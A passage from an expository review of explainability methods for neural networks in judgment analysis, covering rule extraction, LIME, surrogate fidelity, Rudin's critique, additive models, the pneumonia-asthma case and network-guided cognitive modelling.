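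The low scores may be partly due to how the methods were tested. Katakam took the correct attributions from the rule that generated the data, not from the network. The networks fitted their noisy training cases perfectly, so they had probably learned to use some of the irrelevant inputs, and a method that correctly reported this would have scored lower. For the two harder rules, Katakam also defined the correct attribution as the gradient multiplied by the input, which is only one of the possible comparisons.

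*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the first problem by using networks whose weights the researchers set by hand, as in the example network, so the right answer comes from the network itself. But the researchers still had to choose a baseline before they could determine that answer.

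## Can a network be restated as rules or a simpler model?

A small network can sometimes be restated as a rule or an equation. If every cue is either 0 or 1, the example network reduces to one rule, which gives a 4 to anyone with both steady income and low debt and a 0 to everyone else. If cues can also take values between 0 and 1, the equation y = 4·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) gives every score exactly. Larger networks seldom reduce to anything this simple, so analysts usually settle for a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the network's answers. They can then measure the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the network, by comparing the two models' predictions.

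### Opening the network or only questioning it

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on turning trained networks into rules, a line of work that began in 1988. Most surveys sort the methods by a scheme from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Decompositional methods derive a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combine the rules. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods examine the units but derive rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

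To decompose the example network, treat each hidden unit as on or off and count a score of 3 or more as an acceptance:

- h1 is on if the applicant has steady income and low debt.
- h2 is on if the postcode is well rated.
- h3 is on if the postcode is well rated.
- The network accepts if h1 is on and either h2 is on or h3 is off.

Substituting the first three rules into the last gives "steady income and low debt, and a postcode that is either well rated or not". The postcode condition is always true, so it can be removed.

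The rewritten loan network has three units, for steady income, low debt and weakness on both. Its output rule is different: accept if at least two of the three units are on. This is an m-of-n rule, meaning at least m of n conditions must hold. An applicant who is weak on both can't have steady income or low debt, so the final rule is again to accept applicants with both steady income and low debt.

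A pedagogical method would run either network on all eight combinations and write down the same rule. That is easier here, but 30 yes-or-no cues would have more than a billion combinations.

Decomposition is difficult partly because hidden units are often neither on nor off. For example, h1 is 0.5 for an applicant at 0.75 on both merits. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most methods expect discrete inputs and outputs and suit networks with few layers. Decomposition can also produce many rules. Without m-of-n rules, "at least five of these ten conditions" takes 252 separate rules, one for each set of five.

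### TREPAN

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented in the mid-1990s. It produces a decision tree, a series of tests that sorts each case into a final answer:

1. Replace the correct answers in the training files with the network's answers.
2. Start with a single group containing all the cases.
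3. Pick the group where another test could most improve fidelity. The priority of a group is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those that the tree currently gets wrong about the network.
4. Collect at least 1,000 cases for that group. If there are too few real ones, invent more that satisfy the tests leading to the group, and run the network on them.
5. Find the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then see whether adding conditions to make an m-of-n test separates them better.
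6. Split the group by that test. Stop splitting any new group in which the network almost always gives the same answer.
7. Repeat from step 3 until no groups are left to split or the tree has 15 tests.

For the loan network, a tree with no tests would refuse everyone. If each cue is equally likely to be 0 or 1, refusing everyone is wrong for a quarter of applicants, so the priority is 1 × 0.25. Income and debt tie as the best first condition. Adding the other gives the test "at least two of steady income and low debt", which matches the network perfectly.

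The invented cases are TREPAN's main advantage over ordinary tree-growing, which has fewer files to use in choosing each test as the tree gets deeper. However, TREPAN draws each cue's value separately, so, like shuffling, it can create combinations that never occur in the files. Part of the tree may then describe how the network treats applicants who will never appear in practice.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees directly from the data. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages of new cases.

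| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

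The TREPAN trees were small and fairly faithful, and more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. But an m-of-n test takes longer to read than a single condition, and TREPAN's promoter tree contained about 24 conditions in all, twice as many as the C4.5 tree. Craven and Shavlik used size as a measure of comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees. The networks were also small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The selection procedure allowed networks with no hidden units, so some may have been little more than logistic regressions.

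### LIME

A surrogate for one small part of a network can be simpler than a surrogate for the whole. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a linear model around one case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
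4. Select a limited number of inputs and fit a weighted regression of the network's answers on them.

The regression coefficients are the explanation. If the copies change each rating by no more than 0.1, the coefficients equal the gradients. For the applicant at (0.3, 0.3, 1), they are all 0. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), they are 4 for income, 4 for low debt and 0 for postcode. Each surrogate matches the network perfectly within its own 0.1 range, but income has no effect in the first and a large effect in the second.

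A wider neighbourhood changes both results. If the copies cover all possible ratings evenly and have equal weight, both applicants get coefficients of 2, 2 and 0, and the line explains 75% of the variation in the network's scores.

For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues switch words or patches off instead of changing ratings slightly. Doing the same to the applicant at (1, 1, 1) gives eight copies, and the coefficients depend on how quickly the weight falls as more cues are switched off:

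| Weight multiplied by, for each cue switched off | Income | Low debt | Postcode | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 80% |
| 1/10 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 0 | 95% |

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing users the result. To test whether LIME finds the right inputs, they trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. But the classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees, because the test needed models whose important words could be read directly.

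### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate with high fidelity to the network can still misdescribe the officer. If the officer considers debt but the network has learned to use the postcode instead, the surrogate "steady income and a well-rated postcode" has perfect fidelity but is wrong about the officer's criteria.

A surrogate can also be right where the network is wrong. In the promoter task, which was to decide whether a stretch of DNA is a site where the copying of a gene begins, TREPAN's tree matched the correct answers more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%). There were only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The percentages imply that the tree alone was right in about 6% of all cases and the network alone in about 9%. The cases where only the tree was right raise its accuracy but lower its fidelity to the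 network.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well a straight-line surrogate can reproduce a whole network:

linearity = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's answers)

A score of 1 means the network is effectively a linear regression. The score depends on the applicants as well as the network. The example network scores 0.67 if the cues are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 0.75 if ratings are spread evenly.

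Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs. It explained 87% of the variance in costs, compared with 78% for an ordinary linear regression. The network's linearity was 0.92, meaning that a linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in its predictions. But no linear surrogate can predict the costs better than the best-fitting linear regression on the same cases, so the network's whole advantage came from the 8% that the surrogate missed.

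Eshbaugh reports that the surrogate did much worse than the regression, explaining only 67% of the variance. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others, though the main point does not depend on it. If all the models were fitted and scored on the same cases, adding a straight-line correction to the network would have raised its score from 87% to about 98%.

A second experiment, on California house prices, shows that fidelity can stay the same while accuracy changes. Eshbaugh trained the network on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. Within that range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's, which was 0.52. In the richest tenth of areas, which were left out of training, the surrogate's error was 0.09 smaller than the network's. Linearity was about 0.65 in both groups.

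For a judgment analyst, the surrogate's errors can add to the network's. If a network matches the officer's decisions in 95% of cases and a surrogate matches the network in 95%, the surrogate may match the officer in as few as 90%.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't trust it in any given case unless they know which cases those are.

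Rudin added that even a surrogate that matches a model's predictions almost perfectly may use different inputs from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other inputs that correlate with race. She proposed calling surrogates "summaries of predictions", and preferred models that people can read from the start, some of which are networks. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS did.

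A separate explanation can match the original model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a collection of decision trees into a single tree with identical predictions, and the short equation for the loan network is also exact. Rudin could fairly answer that the bank should use the equation and discard the network. But the analyst may need the network to find the equation. Craven and Shavlik's method produced more accurate trees from a network than C4.5 produced from the data.

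Most philosophers who disagree with Rudin accept that surrogates are imperfect. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares surrogates to the ideal gas law, which helps people understand gases even though it falsely assumes that gas molecules do not attract each other. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly argues that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate useful idealizations from deceptive explanations.

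The comparison is good, but physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, whereas someone given the coefficients 4, 4 and 0 does not know that they stop applying once the two ratings add up to less than 1. Fleisher also accepts that a refused loan applicant is entitled to the true reason, so a bank should cite low income only if low income drove the decision.

Partial explanations have helped people in some experiments. In one, LIME's inexact explanations were enough to reveal a large fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

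Explanations have had mixed results in medicine and elsewhere. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists using an AI system with highlighted images were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than the system alone. It also cites studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a system, or made the person and system together less accurate. Highlighted images are not surrogates, so this evidence bears only indirectly on Rudin's argument.

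### Repeated runs and poor fits

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so its coefficients can change from run to run. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among LIME's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of choosing a neighbourhood when there are many inputs. But agreement between runs is not evidence of fidelity. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, applied LIME to networks with four hidden layers on eight data sets. They measured stability by how similar the coefficients were in repeated runs, with 1 meaning the same pattern every time, and fidelity by R², the share of the network's local variation that the surrogate explained. They also tried a more flexible surrogate, a decision tree with gradual splits. Four of the data sets show the range of results:

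| Data set | Linear: stability | Linear: fidelity | Flexible tree: stability | Flexible tree: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.973 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.980 | 0.24 | 0.816 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.990 | 0.71 |

On the Californian housing data, the linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time but missed 70% of the variation it was supposed to explain. Making more copies reduces the random differences between runs, but it doesn't help a linear surrogate fit a curve. The flexible tree was more faithful on seven of the eight data sets but slightly to considerably less stable on all eight. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also found that a curved local surrogate followed neural networks more closely than LIME. These more faithful explanations are harder to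 read.

Even a perfect fit at one case may provide little information about the whole network. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. They proved that gradients, which LIME approximates, are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the model has no steep slopes or sharp bends, or that the explanation holds throughout a region.

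The two LIME explanations of the loan network are much more informative when they include the regions where they hold. If the bank states that the coefficients 4, 4 and 0 hold for every applicant whose income and debt ratings sum to more than 1, an applicant rated 0.75 on both can start from the score of 4 at (1, 1, 1) and work out a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. If the bank adds that everyone else scores 0, the two statements reproduce the network exactly. For a larger network, the bank would need a separate statement for each region.

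## Do other kinds of network yield usable cue weights?

Some do, with limits. Judgment analysts have tried two kinds of network that do not use backpropagation. Both produced a number for each cue or group of cues, but these numbers leave out much of what an analyst would want to know. A third kind, the additive network, uses backpropagation but processes each cue separately, so an analyst can plot exactly what each cue contributes to the score. It needs an extra term to model the loan officer who requires both merits.

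### JANNET

High-dose radiation for head and neck cancer can damage the jawbone, and pulling a tooth afterwards may leave a wound that doesn't heal. Dentists therefore must decide which teeth to remove before treatment. In *Preradiation Dental Decisions in Patients with Head and Neck Cancer*, Bruins (2001) worked with Cooksey, the textbook author, to study how they make this decision. Bruins sent 48 written cases to 54 surgeons and hospital dentists in North America, Australia and Europe, and 44 returned usable answers. The analysis used three cues: whether the tooth was "strategic" (important for the mouth to work), its dental condition, and the planned radiotherapy. For each case, the clinician chose to extract the tooth, treat it or do nothing.

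Bruins and Cooksey first fitted a regression to each clinician's answers, then abandoned all 44 models because the residuals violated the assumptions of regression. They took these violations as a sign of strongly nonlinear judgment. The violations may partly reflect the form of the answers, since a choice among three actions cannot produce normally distributed residuals, even if the clinician simply adds up the cues.

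Their alternative was JANNET (Judgment Analysis via Neural NETwork), which uses a separate probabilistic neural network for each clinician. Each network stores the clinician's cases and predicts the answer to a new case by averaging the stored answers, giving more weight to those from cases that most resemble the new one. It outputs a probability for each of the three actions. Training takes a single pass through the cases.

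To obtain a cue weight, Bruins and Cooksey ran the network on all 12 combinations of the cues. For one clinician, the probabilities of extraction were:

| Dental risk | Radiation dose | Strategic tooth | Nonstrategic tooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lower | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Low | Over 55 gray | 0.381 | 0.019 |
| Medium | Lower | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Medium | Over 55 gray | 0.004 | 0.128 |
| High | Lower | 0.014 | 0.011 |
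| High | Over 55 gray | 0.798 | 0.905 |
| Average | | 0.199 | 0.177 |

The cue weight for tooth function is the ratio of the two averages, 0.199 / 0.177 = 1.124, which Bruins and Cooksey call a likelihood ratio. (The column labels follow their definition of the ratio. One of their examples labels the two kinds of tooth the other way round, which would make more clinical sense here and would give a ratio of 0.89.)

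The separate rows suggest that tooth function did affect this clinician's extractions, although an average ratio so close to 1 implies almost no effect. In the network's output for a high dose, extraction was 20 times as likely for a strategic tooth as for a nonstrategic one when the dental risk was low, but 32 times as likely for a nonstrategic tooth when the risk was medium. The average hides this reversal, much as the regression in the loan officer example gave income a weight of 2 although no applicant gained 2 points from it. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, because 48 cases provide an average of only four answers per combination.

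Bruins and Cooksey then used a clustering program to group clinicians with similar ratios:

| Group | Clinicians | Ratio for extraction | Ratio for treatment | Ratio for no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.60 | 3.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 32 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 13.65 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 6.28 | 0.65 |

Clinicians in the largest group were about 1.5 times as likely to treat a strategic tooth as a nonstrategic one. The ratio was 13.65 for the single clinician in group 3, which Bruins and Cooksey interpreted as a willingness to risk complications to save a useful tooth. That is plausible, but the ratio can also become very large when a clinician rarely treats nonstrategic teeth, because the denominator is then tiny. The groups mostly reflect this ratio because it varies far more than the other two.

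The method gives analysts a ratio they can compare across judges. They calculate it by querying the network without examining its internal structure, so they could calculate the same ratio from a backpropagation network. With only 12 combinations, counting each clinician's answers might have given similar results. Bruins and Cooksey checked their software on two standard medical data sets but did not report how accurately the networks predicted the 44 clinicians' judgments.

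### LAMSTAR

Yoon and colleagues used a LAMSTAR network, short for "large memory storage and retrieval". The analyst first sorts the inputs into groups. Whenever a group contributes significantly to a prediction during training, the program stores a new unit for that group. A group's link weight is its final number of units, so it measures how often the group was useful.

They tested the method on data from an air-traffic experiment by Bass and Pritchett. Six engineering students watched a cockpit display that showed their own aircraft and an intruder. After 15 to 30 seconds, they judged the probability that the two would come within five nautical miles of each other. Each student judged the same 45 trials.

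For all six students, LAMSTAR's predictions correlated more closely with the judgments than a regression's did (t = 4.21, p = 0.01). The regression was better at predicting the criterion, the actual probability of the aircraft coming too close. Yoon and colleagues concluded that LAMSTAR was better at capturing how people judge, at least in this task, and attributed the regression's advantage to the criterion being linear.

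The comparison does not establish this, because the two models had different inputs. The regression used two cues that the experimenters had calculated: the distance by which the aircraft would miss each other and a measure of the uncertainty in their positions. LAMSTAR used nine simpler measurements, such as speeds, headings and distances. If the students were reacting directly to the intruder's heading, LAMSTAR could have fitted their judgments better for that reason alone. The regression's inputs gave it an advantage in predicting the criterion, because the experimenters had calculated the criterion from the predicted miss distance and its uncertainty.

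Yoon and colleagues also measured fit on the same 45 trials used to build the models. A flexible model can match some of the random variation in 45 judgments without having learned anything about the judge. They noticed that LAMSTAR's fits to the judgments and to the criterion were much closer together than the regression's, as one would expect if the fit depended more on LAMSTAR's flexibility than on how the students judged. Predicting new trials would have been a fairer test, and the original experiment included further sessions that might have supplied them.

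The link weights were only moderately useful. The course group had the largest weight for five of the six students, and the distance group had the smallest for all six. But the course group contained the headings of both aircraft and the error in the course, so its weight doesn't show which of these a student relied on, or whether a higher value made the student more or less worried.

The regression weights were more informative here despite the poorer fit. Four students correctly gave the expected miss distance a negative weight. The other two, who were also the least accurate, gave it a positive weight, as if aircraft that would pass further apart were more likely to come too close. An instructor could use that finding. Yoon and colleagues found no clear relationship between the link weights and accuracy, and acknowledged that link weights are harder to interpret than regression weights.

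### Additive networks

Both methods try to extract a cue weight from a network that has already mixed the cues together. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, prevented the mixing. Their model is

g(expected y) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fK(xK)

Each f is a small neural network that receives only one cue, and backpropagation trains all of them together. For a numerical score, g leaves the value unchanged, and for a yes-or-no answer, it converts the probability to log-odds, as in logistic regression. If every f is a straight line, the model is an ordinary regression.

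The analyst can interpret these small networks without reading their weights. Running the income network on every income from 0 to 1 gives a curve that fully describes how the model uses income. For a lender who cares about income only up to a certain level, the curve would rise and then go flat. Agarwal and colleagues shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training files. An applicant's score is then the constant β plus one number read from each curve, with each number measured relative to the average applicant.

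One test of the additive network resembles judgment analysis because it predicted people's credit scores, which a scoring system produces. The typical error was 4.34 for linear regression, 3.49 for the additive network and 3.32 for an unrestricted neural network. Allowing curves instead of straight lines therefore achieved most of the unrestricted network's improvement over linear regression.

The curves describe the model exactly, but they may not describe the judge. Agarwal and colleagues trained additive networks with two types of hidden unit on data about deaths in intensive care. One type produced much more jagged curves, yet the two were about equally accurate. They also recommend training several networks and plotting all their curves together to show where they differ. This would not fix the problem of correlated cues, because a network can still divide the cues' combined effect between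 their curves in many ways.

### A term for two cues

An additive network cannot reproduce the loan officer's rule, because it adds a separate curve for each cue, so the effect of income cannot depend on debt.

If the cues are all zeros and ones, a curve has only two points and might as well be a straight line. The best additive network is then identical to the officer's regression, −1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2. If ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best version is

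y = 2·x1² + 2·x2² − 2/3

This explains 80% of the variance, slightly more than the 75% for a straight line. It still gives 1.33 to an applicant with steady income and heavy debt, who should get 0.

The remedy is to add terms for pairs of cues:

g(expected y) = β + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

One pair term for income and debt is enough for each of the two loan officers. In the table, "curves" includes the constant.

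| Income x1 | Low debt x2 | "Both": curves | "Both": pair term | Score | "Either": curves | "Either": pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The two officers have the same curves for income and debt, just as they had the same regression weights, but their pair terms have opposite signs. An analyst can draw a pair term as a heat map, with one cue on each axis and color showing the number of points.

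Pair terms make the single curves harder to interpret because, as *dnamite* (2025) notes, a cue's own curve no longer shows its whole contribution once the cue appears in a pair term. The division between curves and pair terms is also partly a convention. The first officer's rule could equally be written as a single pair term, 4·x1·x2, with no curves. The table follows the convention that a pair term must average zero over each of its cues.

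Pair terms also cannot fully represent a rule that involves three cues. If an officer requires steady income, low debt and a deposit, and each is equally likely to be present or absent, curves alone explain 43% of the variance. Adding all three pair terms raises this to 86%. Explaining the rest requires a term for all three cues together, which is hard to draw.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models comes from a project of the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described the case in 2015. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen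 patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

Another team had trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, and one of its rules stated that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk about the project, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

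The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually prompt care. The project therefore used logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let someone change the weight by hand.

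Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. It had 46 single terms and 10 pair terms, with curves built from small decision trees instead of neural networks. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.854 without the pair terms and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model was about as accurate as they were.

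Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The curve for heart rate also led the researchers to notice that the files contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as 0.

An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it would make asthma neutral in the model, although doctors believe it is dangerous, and would leave in place the chronic lung disease term, which may carry some of the same pattern. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, remarks that the model suits a health insurer as it is, since an insurer wants to predict outcomes under the usual care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

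### The cost in accuracy

Rudin's advice to use readable models is easier to follow if they predict nearly as well as opaque ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. All 20 data sets were tables with a row for each case and a column for each cue, as in judgment analysis.

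Newer comparisons suggest that interpretable models are slightly but fairly regularly less accurate. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is an ongoing contest on 51 data sets chosen by hand from 1,053. The entrants include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a tree-based additive model of the kind used for pneumonia. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which tracks the standings, puts EBM about 160 points behind LightGBM, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. The points work like chess ratings, so a 160-point gap means that LightGBM should do better about 72% of the time, though the ratings don't show by how much.

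Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports the size of the errors, which depends heavily on the data. The table shows two of Koike's six data sets; lower numbers are better.

| Model | California house prices | Hourly bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.728 | 141.9 |
| EBM with single curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 |
| BAM with 15 terms | 0.589 | 66.0 |
| EBM with pair terms | 0.462 | 49.4 |
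| Neural network | 0.512 | 56.1 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 0.469 | 40.6 |

Pair terms halved EBM's error for bicycle rentals, probably because the cues interact strongly. EBM with pair terms beat the neural network on all six data sets, though only narrowly on one, and beat XGBoost on four. But Koike did not tune the models, and a carefully tuned network might have done better.

The most accurate of these additive models may no longer be readable. EBM's default setting allows five pair terms per cue, which would mean 65 heat maps for the 13 cues in the bicycle data. Koike argues that such plots are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. BAM, Koike's own model, therefore allows each pair term only one smooth hill or valley. It uses backpropagation to choose both the pairs and the shapes. In a model of survival on the *Titanic*, one hill raised the predicted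 chances of women in first class, and one valley lowered those of older passengers in third class. Fifteen plots of this kind are much easier to examine than 65 irregular ones, but BAM's error on the bicycle data was a third larger than EBM's.

Researchers have recently tried other ways to make networks readable without restricting them to curves and pairs. *XNNTab* (2025) reports a network that beat other readable models on nearly every data set tested and matched or slightly trailed XGBoost. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that shows each cue's separate effect and was about as accurate as its opaque counterpart. But separate effects alone would not distinguish the two loan officers.

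The choice among readable models can matter as much as the choice between readable and opaque ones. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting numbers, while linear models ranked near the bottom. Most methods were about equally good at choosing between two categories, with EBM only slightly ahead. Replacing a regression might therefore help an analyst more when the judge gives scores than when the judge only accepts or refuses.

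These comparisons may be a poor guide to small studies of judgment. TabArena excludes data sets with fewer than 500 training cases, whereas Bruins and Cooksey had 48 per clinician and Yoon and colleagues had 45 per student. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models compete particularly well with neural networks when data are scarce. But even an additive model could easily fit its curves to chance variation in 45 judgments, so an analyst with so few cases would need to test the curves on judgments not used to fit them.

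## Have networks that predict people's choices also explained them?

Networks that predict people's choices have explained them only with researchers' help. In several large studies, researchers used an opaque network to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, then improved a readable theory where the network's predictions were more accurate. This is probably the best reply to the black-box objection, because the network can remain a black box.

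In the loan officer's files, for example, when the cues are all 0 or 1, the regression explains two thirds of the variance in the scores and the example network explains all of it, so the regression must be missing something. The network's scores are one point higher than the regression's for applicants who have both merits or neither, and one point lower for those who have exactly one. This pattern suggests that the missing term is the product x1·x2. Adding it to the regression explains the remaining variance and gives the analyst an equation for the scores.

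The analyst could look for the same pattern in the officer's own scores. But real scores also vary by chance, so a regression's errors include both chance variation and any systematic pattern it missed. If a network predicts new files better than the regression does, it must have captured some of that systematic pattern. The difference in accuracy is only a minimum estimate of what the regression misses, since a better network might capture more.

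### Moral dilemmas

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Collect a very large number of choices that cover many kinds of problem.
2. Fit a readable model and a network to them.
3. Find the kinds of problem where the network predicts better.
4. Describe each kind as a new feature, and add it to both models.
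5. Go back to step 3 and repeat.

They tried it on data from the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars that had collected roughly 40 million decisions. They used 12,478,340 decisions about dilemmas in which an empty car could save the pedestrians on only one side of the road. Forty-two inputs described each dilemma: which of 20 types of character were on each side, which side the car was on, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

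The readable model gives each side a value:

value = Σ uᵢ·lᵢ + Σ λₘ·fₘ

Here lᵢ is 1 if character type i is on that side and 0 if not, and uᵢ is how much people value that type. Similarly, fₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to that side, and λₘ is the principle's importance. The predicted share of people who save the left side is

e^(left value) / (e^(left value) + e^(right value))

If the left side's value is 1 higher than the right's, for example, the model predicts that 73% of people will save the left. The first version had two principles. One lowered a side's value if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other lowered it if its pedestrians were crossing illegally.

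| Model | Correct predictions of new decisions |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same value | 57.1% |
| One value for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus two principles | 76.3% |
| The same, plus six kinds of dilemma | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The fifth row came from comparing the readable model in the fourth row with the network. In one dilemma, a dog was crossing legally and a male doctor illegally, and the car would have to swerve to save the doctor. The readable model predicted that 69% of people would save the dog, because its penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving outweighed the doctor's higher value. The network predicted 29%, and the actual figure was 31%. In another dilemma, 11% of people saved a man rather than a boy, while the readable model predicted 42% and the network 10%.

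Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people responded to the kind of dilemma, such as people against animals or old against young, and paid less attention to the traffic signal when they did. The game's designers had built in six kinds of dilemma, including those two, so the researchers added all six to the readable model. This closed about three quarters of the gap between that model and the network.

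The players had not been given the list of six, so the network's advantage pointed to a real pattern in their choices. But the designers' list made the pattern much easier to complete, and an analyst with a loan officer's files would have no such list. A further look at the errors suggested that people no longer clearly favour humans over animals when all the humans are criminals.

The method needs a lot of data. The network overtook the readable models only when it had more than about 100,000 decisions to learn from. Bruins had 48 judgments per clinician, too few to use a network this way.

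### Choices between gambles

Another way to use a network is to put it inside a theory. Economists have long assumed that people judge a gamble by its expected utility: the value they place on each payoff, multiplied by its probability and added up. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, assumes that people also distort the probabilities:

value of a gamble = Σ u(xᵢ)·π(pᵢ)

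Each xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ is its probability. Theorists had proposed many formulas for the curves u and π. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) trained small networks to learn the curves from people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. An analyst can plot the learned curves, as with an additive network.

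The learned curves predicted better than any of the theorists' formulas. A network with no theory built in did better still, especially because it could let the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where this network most outperformed prospect theory. Many included a dominated gamble, one that is worse than the other in every respect. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain outcome.

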